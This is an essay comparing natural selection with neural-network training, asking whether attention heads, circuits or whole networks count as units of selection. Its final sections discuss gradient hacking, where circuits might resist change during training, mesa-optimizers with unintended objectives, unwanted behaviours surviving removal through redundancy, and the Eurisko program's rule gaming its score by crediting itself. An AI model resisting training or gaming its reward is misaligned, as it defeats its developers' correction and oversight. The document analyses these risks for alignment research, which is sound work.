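$$\Delta\bar\theta = M f + b + \xi$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the traits of organisms or the weights of a network. The force $f$ is how steeply performance rises as $\theta$ changes. The metric $M$ determines how far a given force moves $\theta$ in each direction. The bias $b$ includes other systematic influences, such as the momentum that many training methods carry over from earlier steps, and $\xi$ is random noise.

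When natural selection acts on a single trait, $f$ is the slope of fitness against the trait, and $M$ is the trait's variance in the population. In plain gradient descent, $f$ is the slope of the loss with its sign reversed, and $M$ is a constant, the learning rate. If $f$ is 2, a population with a variance of 0.01 and a network with a learning rate of 0.01 would both move by 0.02.

Selection and gradient descent still behave very differently. If every member of the population is identical, the variance is zero and selection changes nothing, however steep the slope. Gradient descent still moves a single network by 0.02, even though there are no variants to choose from. Frank gets from populations to single networks by letting the variation shrink towards zero, which keeps the form of the formula but leaves no variants for selection to choose among. The slope across variants then becomes the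 slope at one point, and $M$ has to come from something other than variance.

Frank calls the law a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis. In the Price equation, an item's fitness is its share after the change divided by its share before, so the equation is true by definition. It holds for finches, grains of sand and savings accounts, so the fact that it holds for heads can't be evidence that heads reproduce.

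An identity can still be useful. Frank's formula shows how Newton's method, an older technique for finding the best value of a function, corresponds to the standard equation for the evolution of several traits at once. Bourrat, in *A Pricean formalization of Gaia*, uses the Price equation to argue that natural selection can extend to things that do not reproduce. The equation shows that this extension is consistent, but we have to look at what happens to the parts to know whether the extended concept explains anything about a particular case.

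### What training does to the parts that remain

Some processes in neural networks resemble the beach. Pruning is the clearest example, because it only removes parts. The circles that Ding and colleagues studied also come close, since a circle's initial strength affected whether it lasted. However, new circles could form during training, whereas feldspar never comes back to a beach.

Attention heads fit less well because ordinary training doesn't remove any. One could say that roles, rather than heads, persist or disappear, and then Papale's two minimal conditions seem possible to meet. The heads vary, and because each training step is small, the network's state changes little from one step to the next, which is enough for memory.

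It is unclear whether useful roles last longer *because* they are useful. Arthur, who counts neural networks as an example of cumulative selection, argues that good states persist because the gradient is small when the loss is small. This is true of the network as a whole, but the heads share one error signal. Once some heads have solved a task, a head that contributed little can also persist, like the weak path in the earlier example. Weight decay can gradually remove such weak contributions, and where it does, something like differential persistence occurs. But strong roles can also disappear, as those of some early induction heads in OLMoE did.

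A more basic difference from the beach is that gradient descent rewrites the parts that remain. Weathering removes the other minerals and leaves the quartz much as it was, so a grain on the beach is as hard as it was in the granite. A name mover in the finished model began as random numbers, and the fact that it lasted doesn't explain why it moves names. Explaining that requires knowing how training changed the head, whereas the beach can be explained by what happened to the other minerals. In the Price equation, with each head counted once, the change in the heads is all in the second term.

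Arthur's version of selection can accommodate rewriting because it assumes that persisting things will change. In this version, the whole network is the one thing that persists, its weights are the features that vary, and a low learning rate protects earlier gains. Selection would therefore act on successive states of a single network, not among its heads.

The account also needs the variation to be random, and in gradient descent most of it isn't. Each step uses a random sample of the training text, which adds some noise, but the calculation then determines which way to move every weight. Arthur gives learning French as an example of change that is *not* cumulative selection, since people don't learn it by speaking gibberish until someone answers. Gradient descent seems closer to learning French than to cumulative selection.

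An experimenter could make heads behave more like grains of quartz by freezing their weights at the random starting values and allowing training only to switch heads off. Any improvement would then come entirely from which heads remained. This would be selection by persistence, and it would be limited in the way Okasha describes, because the network could keep only heads that were present at the random start.

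## What does copying between parts of a network look like when it does happen?

A network that could replace its worst heads with copies of its best would not be limited to the heads it started with. The copies could vary, and the network could then copy the best of them. Ordinary training does nothing like this, but neuroscientists have proposed ways it might happen in brains, and engineers have built it into some artificial networks.

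### Neural Darwinism and Crick's objection

The debate in brain science goes back to Gerald Edelman, who also helped popularize the term "degeneracy". *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) describes him as a leading figure in establishing that the immune system learns by selection. The body makes immune cells with a huge, partly random variety of receptors, and the cells whose receptors fit an invader multiply. Edelman thought something similar happens in the brain. The review *Neural Darwinism* (Edelman, 1993) dates this theory to 1978.

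Edelman's units are groups of neurons that are densely connected to each other and tend to fire together. The groups are wired differently from the start, so some respond better than others to a given stimulus. Changes in the synapses, the connections between neurons, then strengthen the groups that respond better and weaken the rest.

Francis Crick reviewed the theory in 1989 and saw no worthwhile analogy with natural selection, because a successful group of neurons strengthens its connections instead of multiplying as a successful immune cell does. He accepted that one could talk about the selection of synapses, but added that "this would describe almost all theories of neural nets". His remark also applies to attention heads, since training strengthens and weakens them without making new ones.

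The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod came to the opposite conclusion. He treated a group's probability of responding to a stimulus as its reproductive success. He also treated the group's later state as the offspring of its earlier state, which is much like counting a head as its own descendant.

Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, trace the disagreement to two meanings of "selection". Edelman's neuronal groups do undergo selection in George Price's sense, which, like the Price equation, doesn't require reproduction. John Maynard Smith's concept of a unit of evolution is narrower, because a unit must multiply, have heredity and vary. A mule doesn't qualify because it can't multiply. Neuronal groups don't multiply either, so Fernando and colleagues conclude that "neural Darwinism" is the wrong name for Edelman's theory.

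### What copying adds to a search

To explain why copying matters, Fernando and colleagues imagine robots searching for the highest point in a mountain range. If the robots only compete, those on higher ground get more of the available moves, but no robot learns where another one is. If they can also communicate, a robot on high ground can call others to join it, and they copy its position. Edelman's theory resembles the first case because it includes competition but no copying.

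The researchers then compared search methods on the real problem of designing a controller that steers a robot towards a white triangle and away from a rectangle under changing light. Each method could test 8 million designs, and a perfect score was 1.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Hill climbing from random starts, five versions | 0.03 to 0.15 |
| Population with competition but no copying | 0.38 |
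| Populations with competition and copying, two versions | 0.82 and 1.00 |

The population that scored 0.38 followed the same procedure as the one that scored 1.00, except that good designs couldn't spread to other members. This is strong evidence that copying made the difference on this task. But the researchers chose the task for its difficulty, and they note that hill climbing can do just as well on smoother problems. All these methods also changed the designs blindly, whereas gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight. So the result doesn't show that a language model would learn better if it copied its heads.

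### How one group of neurons could copy another's connections

Fernando, Karishma and Szathmáry (2008), in *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology*, propose a mechanism for copying a pattern of connections. Suppose one layer of neurons has a strong connection from neuron A to neuron B. A second layer contains their counterparts, A′ and B′, with only weak, random connections between them. The copying works as follows:

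1. Each neuron in the original layer has a strong link to its counterpart, so A′ fires just after A.
2. Random signals make neurons in the original layer fire, one at a time. When A fires, it sets off B.
3. A′ and B′ therefore fire in the same order as A and B, even though the connection between A′ and B′ is still weak.
4. The synapses in the new layer strengthen when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, and weaken when the order is reversed. This rule, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity, comes from observations of real neurons. The connection from A′ to B′ grows until it matches the original.

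The links between the layers work like base pairing in DNA, which lines up the parts of a new strand before they join.

The main difficulty is that neurons can fire in sequence without a direct connection. If A sets off B and B sets off C, then C′ fires soon after A′, and the new layer may acquire a connection from A′ to C′ that the original lacks. The simplest version correctly copied only 2 of 15 patterns of three neurons, or 8 of 15 when the random signals were less frequent. Fernando and colleagues improved it by adding a gate that stops signals from spreading too far within a layer, and neurons that compare the two layers and correct mismatches. By 2012 they had a version that worked without the correcting neurons.

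The improved mechanism copied accurately enough for evolution. In each round of a simulation, the program scored both layers, erased the worse one and copied the better one into its place, with one random new synapse. A circuit of six neurons came very close to a target pattern within 300 rounds, and a circuit of ten neurons also evolved successfully. But the score measured only how closely a circuit resembled the target the experimenters had chosen, so the simulation doesn't show that copying would help a brain solve a problem.

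The mechanism passes the variation test, because an extra connection in the original layer produces an extra connection in the copy. It also makes no new neurons, so a fixed number of heads wouldn't by itself rule out copying among them.

### Copying what a network does

Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, copy activity instead of connections. Their model contains many small networks, each with 1,000 neurons. The connections among those neurons are random and mostly fixed, and training changes only the connections to a single output neuron, which produces a signal that varies over time. Each network compares its signal with its neighbours' signals, and the network with the best signal becomes the teacher. The learner's error at time $t$ is

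$$e(t) = y_{\text{learner}}(t) - y_{\text{teacher}}(t)$$

The earlier example of two units shows how this differs from the shared error signal in a language model. With a shared error, unit $b$ learned to supply whatever unit $a$ did not. Here $a$ stays fixed and $b$ learns to match it, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(b-a)^2$. Unit $b$ again starts at 0.

| Starting value of $a$ | End of $b$ with a shared error | End of $b$ with $a$ as its teacher |
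|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.3 |
| held at 0 | 1 | 0 |

When $a$ is the teacher, the slope is +1 instead of −0.5, and $b$ learns nothing if $a$ has nothing for it to learn. Gradient descent can produce either result, and whether it copies depends on what the error measures. In ordinary training, no head's output is another head's target.

This kind of copying would be hard to detect from weights. A learner in Czégel and colleagues' model reproduces the teacher's signal with quite different internal connections, so the two networks needn't share any structural quirks. Comparing heads' internal arrangements, as suggested earlier, could reveal copied weights but not copied behaviour.

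The signals evolve, and in one run they reached the shortest route around ten Hungarian cities in 11 generations. Every signal has a definite source, so Czégel and colleagues could also draw family trees of the signals. *Cognitive Architecture with Evolutionary Dynamics Solves Insight Problem* describes a related model that has 100 networks of 300 units each and retrains some of them on the best output patterns.

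There is still little evidence that brains do any of this. In 2012, Fernando and colleagues called the evidence circumstantial. Their best example was that one neuron can acquire another's pattern of responses, which is much simpler than the copying their theory needs. They did not know whether units of evolution exist in the brain, and said that possibly nothing larger than a synapse evolves there. In 2021, Czégel and colleagues still described the brain's counterparts of copying and selection as unknown. Hamidi and Deacon also call the proposed mechanisms hypothetical.

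### Paths that spread without multiplying

Fernando, Vasas and colleagues (2011), in *Evolvable Neuronal Paths*, suggest that evolution in a network might not need separate units that multiply. Their unit is a path, the route that activity takes from neuron to neuron. At each neuron, the outgoing connection weights determine the probability of each next step, so a path's frequency is the product of the weights along it.

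In each round, activity takes two paths and the network compares their rewards. Suppose that at a fork, activity takes one path with probability 0.75 and a better one with probability 0.25. If it takes both in the same round, the network multiplies the worse path's weight by 0.9 and the better path's by 1.1, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The probabilities become 0.71 and 0.29. After many rounds, activity takes the better path almost every time.

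New paths form when an active neuron occasionally acquires a bypass, a weak connection that leads around it through another neuron and back to the original route. The new path resembles the old one because it consists mostly of the same neurons.

Fernando and colleagues call paths units of evolution "in a weaker sense", since a path becomes more frequent without producing separate copies. This is growth, as when a head writes more strongly. If each run of activity along a path counted as an individual, nobody could say which earlier run was the parent of which later one. A detour more plausibly has a parent, the path it branches from. It wouldn't exist without that path, and if the path had contained a different neuron further along, the detour would contain it too.

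Evolving paths through a network can work about as well as a standard genetic algorithm, a program that copies and mutates strings of symbols. The two showed no significant difference on difficult packing problems, in which a program chooses the most valuable objects that fit into several knapsacks. Paths were slower on some smoother problems, but they had an advantage when the goal alternated between two opposite patterns every 1,000 rounds. The network kept a separate path for each pattern and returned to it faster as the switches continued, while the genetic algorithm had to start again each time.

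Of these proposals, paths may be the most similar to the circuits in a language model, where one head can belong to several circuits at once. But ordinary training doesn't create random detours, or compare two paths and reward the better one.

### Artificial networks with copied parts

Google DeepMind's PathNet grew out of the same research on brains. *PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with several layers of modules, each of which is itself a small network. A pathway uses only a few modules in each layer. In one experiment, a table of nine numbers described each pathway by listing three of the ten modules in each of three layers.

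The program keeps 64 such descriptions. It picks two at random, trains each pathway briefly by gradient descent, and replaces the worse pathway's description with a copy of the better pathway's. Each number in the copy then has a one in nine chance of mutating. The descriptions therefore vary, multiply, pass on their differences and compete for 64 places, so they meet all four tests.

In the standard version of PathNet, however, only the instructions for using parts of the network evolve, and the modules don't multiply. Two pathways with the same description use the same modules, just as two buses on the same route use the same roads.

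A version for three-dimensional video games also copied the modules themselves. It tracked the average success of the pathways that used each module, and copied the weights of the more successful modules into others in the same layer. Fernando and colleagues found that this sometimes improved performance, but they were still investigating its benefits. The process illustrates what copying between backup heads would involve. One module takes its weights from another, further training makes the two differ, and the program can later copy either one again.

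Some language models also contain copied parts. A mixture-of-experts model replaces an ordinary MLP with several, called experts, and a component called a router sends each token to only a few of them. Developers can "upcycle" an ordinary model into this kind by copying its trained MLP into each expert's place, adding a new router and continuing training. The copies then diverge because the router sends them different tokens. If they all received the same tokens with the same weighting, they would get the same updates and stay identical.

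Copying an MLP to make several experts is much closer to gene duplication than backup heads are. Any quirk the original MLP has when it is copied appears in every expert. The experts are more like siblings than like parent and offspring, though, because changing one expert later doesn't make the same change in the others.

Duplicating layers to enlarge a model also copies the attention heads in those layers, including their quirks. If developers instead merge two models by averaging their weights, each head in the result has two parents, the heads in the same position in the original models. A change in one parent's weights appears in the merged head at half its original size, which gives a slope of 0.5 for each parent. Evolutionary merging also evolves the recipe for combining the models, by searching for recipes that work well.

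| Case | Origin in another part | Variation passed on | Multiplication | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman's neuronal groups | no | no | no | for stronger connections |
| Copied connections | yes | yes | yes, repeatedly | for two layers |
| Copied signals | yes | yes | yes, repeatedly | for neighbouring networks |
| Evolving paths | for new detours | for new detours | weak, mostly growth | for frequency of use |
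| PathNet descriptions | yes | yes | yes, repeatedly | for 64 places |
| PathNet modules, video-game version | yes | yes | yes, repeatedly | for places in a layer |
| Upcycled experts | yes, in the original MLP | yes, at the time of copying | usually once | for tokens, not for copies |
| Backup heads | no good evidence | probably the reverse | no | for remaining error |

### One round of copying or many

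Upcycling usually happens once. It gives the experts a common origin, but useful experts don't leave more copies than the others. Deleting the worst experts would be selection by persistence. To get a Darwinian population, developers would have to refill the empty places with copies of the best experts, let them diverge and repeat the process.

Fernando and colleagues make the same point about the neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux's theory that the young brain grows too many connections and then prunes them. They call this process a "one-shot game" and say repeated rounds of growth and pruning would be closer to evolution. Shah and Khan's pruning rule also cannot refill empty places, and they note that extinction under it is effectively irreversible without mutation.

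Repeated copying also has to be accurate. Suppose a pattern has $n$ connections and the copying process gets each one right with probability $p$. A fraction $p^n$ of copies will then be perfect. If the best pattern leaves $\sigma$ times as many copies as its rivals, it can last only if

$$\sigma\,p^n > 1$$

ignoring the rare cases in which a later error happens to restore it. The ten-neuron circuit had 90 possible connections. If $p$ is 0.99, only about 40% of copies are perfect, so the best pattern must leave about 2.5 times as many copies as its rivals. If $p$ is 0.999, it needs only about 1.1 times as many. Upcycling doesn't face this problem, because a few errors in a single round of copying can't build up.

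Czégel and colleagues found a threshold of this kind in their model. As they added noise to the copied signals, the population suddenly lost its ability to keep good solutions, whereas making selection less strict caused only a gradual decline.

The modules in the video-game version of PathNet meet the basic requirements for a Darwinian population, because they differ from one another, successful ones can leave more copies, and the copies inherit those differences. But gradient descent improves the modules between rounds of copying, and a copy includes whatever the original has learned, whereas puppies don't inherit their parents' training. Copying spreads improvements, but gradient descent probably produces most of them.

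### Does it matter that something else does the copying?

In all of the engineered cases, a program outside the copied part does the copying. These cases can still count as reproduction, because Godfrey-Smith's category of scaffolded reproduction covers genes and viruses, which also depend on outside machinery to copy them. It also doesn't matter that engineers decide what counts as success, just as puppies still inherit their parents' traits when breeders choose which dogs mate.

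However, relying on outside machinery for copying can limit what evolves. Genes code for the enzymes that copy DNA, so a mutation can change how accurately DNA is copied, and selection can act on that change. Fernando and colleagues argue that natural selection can improve how it searches only if the things it acts on encode their own means of replication. A PathNet module can't influence how it is copied, because the experimenters set the rate of copying.

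The machinery would be a more serious problem if it supplied the pattern as well as doing the work. If a program used the same list of random numbers to set the starting weights of two heads, the heads would be identical even in their useless details, but neither would be a copy of the other.

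## Can a subnetwork be a unit of selection?

During ordinary training, a subnetwork is probably not a unit of selection in any of the main senses biologists use. A whole network can be one, because developers copy networks and build on some copies rather than others. The difference matters for AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems do what their developers intend, because some writers compare unwanted parts of networks to selfish genes or cancer cells.

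### Four meanings of "unit of selection"

Suppose faster deer escape predators more often and leave more offspring, which also tend to be fast. The unit of selection could be the deer or the genes that make it fast. Hull's terms allow both answers, because the genes are replicators and the deer is an interactor, which must deal with its environment "as a cohesive whole".

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* (2005), the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd separates two further questions from these: what benefits from selection in the long run, and what has the adaptations that selection produces. For Dawkins, the surviving lines of genes are the ultimate beneficiaries, but the deer has the adaptation, such as fast legs.

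"Adaptation" also has two meanings. Dark peppered moths existed before they became more common in industrial areas, so their colour is an adaptation only in the sense that selection made it common. The beaks of Darwin's finches suit particular foods and have shapes not found in the ancestral population. Lloyd calls this second kind an engineering adaptation.

According to Lloyd, the most common error in interpreting work on interactors is to assume that an interactor must also have adaptations of its own. Biologists once argued this way about groups of animals. In 1966 George Williams pointed out that a trait can benefit a group without having evolved for that reason.

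### Heads, circuits and whole networks

No head passes its structure to another head in ordinary training. But developers often copy an entire trained network, along with every head in it, which might seem to make each head a replicator.

In biology, whether part of a genome can be a unit of selection depends on whether it can separate from the rest, as genes do in sexual reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dawkins was willing to treat the entire genome of an asexual organism as a single replicator. A network that developers always copy whole is like an asexual genome, so its full set of weights is a better candidate for a unit of selection than any one head. Heads would become better candidates if developers regularly moved them between models, because the same head could then do well in many different models.

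Dawkins also distinguished germ-line replicators, which can have an endless line of descendants, from dead-end ones. The DNA in a hen's egg is germ-line, while the DNA in the hen's wing is dead-end. Similarly, a model copy used only to answer users' questions is a dead end, while the copy from which a developer trains the next version is germ-line. In Frank's terms for learning at several levels, training from that copy is heritable learning, because the next version starts from what the previous one learned rather than from random weights.

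A head also isn't an interactor during training, because its effect on the loss doesn't make anything replicate faster or slower. Whole models are interactors when a company tests several and develops only the best. A good name mover may help its model pass the test, as sharp eyes help a hawk survive and breed, but the interactor is still the whole model. The 26 heads that complete names in GPT-2 small depend on each other, so they have a stronger claim than any one head to act as a cohesive whole, but their cohesion doesn't cause anything to replicate.

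Subnetworks have their strongest claim to be units of selection on the question of adaptation. A name mover is well suited to moving names, and its weights are far from their random starting values, so it resembles the finch's beak more than the moth's colour. But a beak is an adaptation of the finch, and it evolved because it helps the finch to eat, not because it helps beaks to survive. Similarly, a name mover is an adaptation of the network, which it helps to predict text.

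| Sense | Single head | Larger subnetwork | Whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replicator | only as part of a copied network, or where engineers copy parts | the same | yes, when developers copy its weights |
| Interactor | affects the loss, but not any rate of copying | the same, though more cohesive | yes, when developers choose which models to build on |
| Long-term beneficiary | has no line of descendants | has no line of descendants | the line of models descended from it |
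| Bearer of adaptations | well suited to a job, as a beak is | the same | yes, in the engineering sense |

### Is gradient descent a form of natural selection?

These answers assume that training itself isn't selection. There is a good mathematical argument that it is, or at least that it does the same thing as one very simple form of selection. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed the following way of training a network without calculating any gradients:

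1. Change every weight by a small random amount, with standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Measure how much the loss has changed. Call this $\Delta L$.
3. If the loss has fallen, keep the changes. If it has risen, keep them with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta L}$, and otherwise restore the old weights.
4. Repeat.

The number $\beta$ sets how strict the test is. When the mutations are very small, the average change in each weight $w$ per trial is

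$$\overline{\Delta w} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$.

To see why, take a network with one weight and let $g$ be the slope of the loss. Mutations of $+\varepsilon$ and $-\varepsilon$ are equally likely. If $+\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $g\varepsilon$, $-\varepsilon$ lowers it by about the same amount. The procedure always keeps $-\varepsilon$, but it keeps $+\varepsilon$ with a probability of only about $1-\beta g\varepsilon$. The average of the two moves is $-\beta g\varepsilon^2/2$, which becomes $-\beta g\sigma^2/2$ because $\varepsilon^2$ averages $\sigma^2$. With many weights, the effects of the other random changes average out.

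The match holds only on average. If $\beta$ is 1, $\sigma$ is 0.1 and the slope is 2, the weight drifts downhill by 0.01 per trial, while its typical random jump is 0.1. On a constant slope, the drift would take about 100 trials to equal the typical random wandering. If the procedure never accepts a rise in the loss, the weight still moves downhill on average, but its average speed no longer depends on the steepness of the slope. Whitelam and colleagues also simulated shallow and deep networks and found that the correspondence can hold for mutations of a realistic size.

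This procedure involves mutation, testing and survival, but no population. Whitelam and colleagues stress that it needs only one network. One can think of each trial as a parent network producing one mutated offspring, after which only one of the two survives.

However, the test accepts or rejects the entire set of changes. Suppose one mutation improves a name mover, which lowers the loss by 0.03, and also damages a backup head, which raises the loss by 0.01. The procedure keeps both changes, including the damage to the backup head, because the network's loss falls by 0.02 overall.

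We could alter the procedure so that each trial changes only one head. Versions of that head would then compete, rather like alleles, but only for that head's position in the network. A successful version would not spread to other positions, so the ancestors of a backup head would be earlier versions of the same head. Even on this reading, the most favourable to selection among parts, no backup head descends from a primary head.

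A defender of selection among parts could reply that, averaged over many trials, each weight moves according to its own effect on the loss. Something similar happens to genes in sexual populations, where recombination tests each allele in many combinations. But an allele can become more common because many organisms carry it. A network in training has only one value for each weight, so no value can become more common than another.

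The result also shows only a limited amount about natural selection in general. Extending it to living populations requires assumptions that aren't quite true: that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on what other organisms are doing, that genomes can vary continuously, and that mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction. Unlike a single network, real populations also contain many variants at once and split into separate species.

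Machine-learning researchers often use "select" in a way that fits this analysis. *Grokking Can Be Steered* describes research on how a learning rule selects one setting of the whole network's weights from the many that fit the training data. By contrast, *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) applies the idea to parts, describing gradient descent as a selective force that amplifies useful patterns among the random starting weights and diminishes the others. This is a fair description of some simple cases, such as two paths that grow in proportion to their own strength. But it leaves out that gradient descent also changes the patterns it amplifies, and that strengthening a pattern does not copy it.

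### Could a group of parts become an individual?

Some units of selection began as groups of separate things. The cells of an animal descend from cells that once lived alone, and most can now reproduce only as part of a body. In *Design for an Individual*, Watson and colleagues (2022) use neural networks to explain how such changes happen, which is another reason to take organised groups of parts seriously as possible units of selection.

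Natural selection can't favour arrangements for the good of a body until there are bodies for it to act on. One proposed solution to this problem is that the environment supplies the groups. For example, microbes may grow in mats around the stems of water reeds. If mats that do well colonise empty stems, selection among mats can begin before the microbes have any adaptations for living together. Watson and colleagues point out that this depends on the right surroundings happening to exist.

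They propose that relationships between organisms can become organised in a similar way to a neural network, which can organise its connections through simple local rules, without a teacher or central control. They also hypothesise that a new individual needs relationships whose result is not just a weighted sum of what the parts do.

The standard example from neural networks is "exclusive or", which is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose we give the inputs weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and switch the output on when the total exceeds a threshold $t$. Each input alone must switch the output on, so $w_1 > t$ and $w_2 > t$. With both inputs off, the output must stay off, so $t \geq 0$. With both inputs on, the total is $w_1 + w_2 > 2t \geq t$, so the output switches on when it should be off. No choice of weights or threshold works, so a network needs an intermediate layer to compute the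 function.

Backup heads don't obviously meet this condition. Roughly, the model can complete the name if the primary heads *or* the backups are working, and a single threshold can compute "or". Induction needs a previous-token head *and* an induction head, and a single threshold can also compute "and". This is a rough application of the hypothesis, and other circuits may well have more complicated relationships, but it suggests that neither redundancy nor dependence is enough to make a group of heads an individual in Watson and colleagues' sense.

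Watson and colleagues also distinguish organismic individuality, which concerns how the parts develop and behave together, from evolutionary individuality, which concerns how the whole evolves. A circuit could have something like the organismic kind, but it would still lack the evolutionary kind because it doesn't reproduce. Its heads also never reproduced separately, so they had no reproductive independence to lose. The comparison therefore supports studying circuits as wholes, but not treating them as units of selection.

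Another argument for counting subnetworks draws on Bourrat's view, quoted by Watson and colleagues, that whenever selection occurs at one level, it occurs at many others too. If a developer discards one model and makes ten copies of another, the second model's circuits become more common along with it. Judged only by the number of copies, selection has favoured the model, its circuits and its heads equally, but it has also favoured arbitrary sets of weights, such as every thousandth one. To show that a circuit was the unit of selection, one would need to show that it made the difference to the developer's choice, and even then the developer copied the whole model rather than the circuit alone.

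### What the comparison with selfish genes needs

In *Genes did misalignment first* (2025), Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, discusses gradient hacking, the possibility that a network, or part of one, could influence how training changes it. Elmore compares misaligned parts of networks with several kinds of biological conflict, but presents the comparisons as speculation.

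One comparison is with meiotic drive, in which one of an organism's two alleles of a gene gets into more than the usual half of its eggs or sperm. The *t* haplotype in mice, a group of genes inherited together, harms sperm that lack it and spreads even though it also impairs the sperm that carry it.

A short calculation shows how powerful this can be. Suppose that a rare allele gets into 90% of a carrier's offspring instead of 50%, but reduces the number of those offspring by a fraction $s$. It spreads if

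$$0.9\,(1-s) > 0.5$$

so it can spread while costing its carriers up to 44% of their offspring. This is possible only because the allele's rate of transmission can differ from that of the genes around it.

Trivers identifies two main sources of conflict within a genome: drive, and differences in how closely genetic elements are related to an organism's relatives. Mitochondrial DNA, for example, usually passes only through mothers. Neither source has a counterpart among heads in ordinary training, because heads are copied only when a developer copies the whole network, and each head is then copied exactly once.

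Elmore applies the comparison to circuits that resist change during training, writing, "They survive because they survive." This requires persistence but no copying, so it could be true of networks, but the lack of copying also makes it not much like meiotic drive. One suggested cause of the resistance is that changing the circuit would increase the loss. If so, the closer biological parallel is the gene for an essential enzyme, which stays much the same for millions of years because nearly every mutation in it harms the organism. Such a gene lasts because it is useful to the whole organism, so it is hardly selfish.

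Elmore also makes the much stronger claim that such circuits may evolve more and more elaborate ways of resisting change. In biology, elaborate defences build up because successful variants multiply. Without copying, some other process would have to retain each small improvement in resistance. Arthur's cumulative selection, in which a single thing changes and its more stable states last longer, shows that this is possible in principle. But gradient descent mostly moves weights in whatever direction lowers the loss, which needn't make any particular circuit more resistant.

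A commenter on Elmore's post imagined circuits that copy themselves through a network and mutate on the way, but didn't think anyone had seen this in a neural network. The commenter instead gave the example of Eurisko, a 1980s program that used explicit rules and could discover new ones. One rule gained a very high score by listing itself as the discoverer of other rules.

### Cancer, subagents and structures that are hard to remove

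Elmore's comparison with cancer concerns a different worry, that training might produce an optimizer with goals of its own. Cancer begins when a line of cells escapes the normal limits on division. Its cells differ and pass on their differences, so selection favours those that better evade the immune system and obtain nutrients. A literal counterpart in a neural network would need parts that divide, vary and pass on their differences.

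The worry does not depend on a subnetwork being a unit of selection. Training only has to find a network that pursues an objective different from the one its developers used to train it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained network that is itself an optimizer, applies it to the neural network as a whole. The paper calls an older framework, which used the term "optimization daemons", potentially misleading. Elmore also offers a comparison that fits better, in which the misaligned optimizer is a whole person rather than a rogue line of cells. Natural selection favoured genes that persist, and it produced people who want sex, including sex that leads to no children.

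*Fruit of Preterition*, a 2026 essay by a researcher working on alignment, goes further in treating parts as agents. It develops a theory of how competing replicators become bound into a larger individual, and its author hopes to apply the theory "to circuits in Claude", Anthropic's language model. Suppose that a part can gain an advantage $s$ by doing $r$ times as much damage to the whole. According to the essay, this can evolve and persist when

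$$\frac{1}{N_{\text{part}}} \leq s \leq \frac{1}{r\,N_{\text{whole}}}$$

where the two $N$s are population sizes. The advantage has to be large enough for selection among the parts to detect, and the damage small enough for selection among the wholes to miss. With a million parts, 10,000 wholes and $r = 1$, $s$ must be between one in a million and one in 10,000.

It is unclear what numbers to put into this formula for a single network in training, because there is only one whole, and its heads don't form a population whose members reproduce at different rates. The essay calls the biology "an elaborate metaphor for neural networks" and leaves the mathematical correspondence to later work. It also suggests that circuits for detecting anomalies might act as police. Such circuits could exist whether or not the metaphor holds, so finding one wouldn't show that the circuits it restrains had ever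 been rival replicators.

*Selection processes for subagents* relies much less on biology. It suggests that the processes that may have given brains several partly independent agents could also operate when neural networks train. Here "selection" means that training favours one kind of architecture over another. An example in the post's discussion shows how a task could favour fairly independent parts. A network has to find the median of two sets of $n$ numbers combined. If every number in one set is smaller than every number in the other, the median is halfway between the largest number in the lower set and the smallest in the higher set, so two parts of the network can work almost separately. If the sets overlap, the parts have to exchange much more information. A network could therefore develop fairly independent parts because the task divides easily, without any part making another, though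 such parts might not count as agents.

The worry that depends least on copying is that an unwanted structure might survive an attempt to remove it. This needs only the kind of redundancy that *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes among induction heads. If an unwanted behaviour had similar redundancy, removing its most visible component would achieve little. The evidence comes from harmless functions such as induction and completing names, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is. A sensible precaution is to test for the behaviour again after the removal and look for components that have become more important.

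| Claim | What it needs | Does it survive without copying? |
|---|---|---|
| A part spreads like a selfish gene | a part that multiplies faster than the whole | no |
| A part develops like a cancer | dividing lineages with heritable differences | no |
| Parts evolve ever better defences | a process that retains and adds to small gains | possibly, but there is no good evidence for it |
| Training produces a network with the wrong objective | a training process that judges results | yes |
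| Training favours partly independent parts | tasks that divide easily | yes |
| An unwanted structure outlasts training | persistence | yes |
| An unwanted function survives removal of a part | redundancy | yes |

### Is it still useful to talk about selection?

Selection language is useful as a short way to say that training keeps what lowers the loss, regardless of how the network achieves it. It also draws attention to the difference between what a process favours and what its products pursue, as in the example of sex. Whitelam and colleagues and Frank both show that mathematical results can also pass between the two fields.

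One can use the language of selection without implying that parts have motives. Shah and Khan state that their "populations" of weights don't optimize objectives or respond strategically to each other. They also say that their method isn't designed to remove many parts in highly redundant networks, so this kind of selection may not eliminate spare heads.

The main danger is that the language brings assumptions from biology with it. Biologists often speak of a gene's interests. Gardner and Úbeda (2017), in *The meaning of intragenomic conflict*, treat genes as agents that maximise their inclusive fitness, which is roughly their success in spreading copies of themselves, including copies in relatives. Genes come into conflict when what is best for one is not best for another. Genes don't literally want anything, but the shorthand works because genes whose effects helped them to spread became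 common. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) mentions theories that extend this language to the brain by treating synapses as self-interested agents or as units of selection like genes. An attention head has no copies to count, so its "interests" would not be shorthand for anything.

Restating claims about selection as claims about what happened to the weights helps guard against error. "Training selected a name mover" becomes "training changed this head until it moved names, because that lowered the loss", which is true. "Name-moving evolved backups to protect itself" would have to mean that functions with backups outlasted functions without them because they had backups. But without dropout, training removes no heads for a backup to replace.
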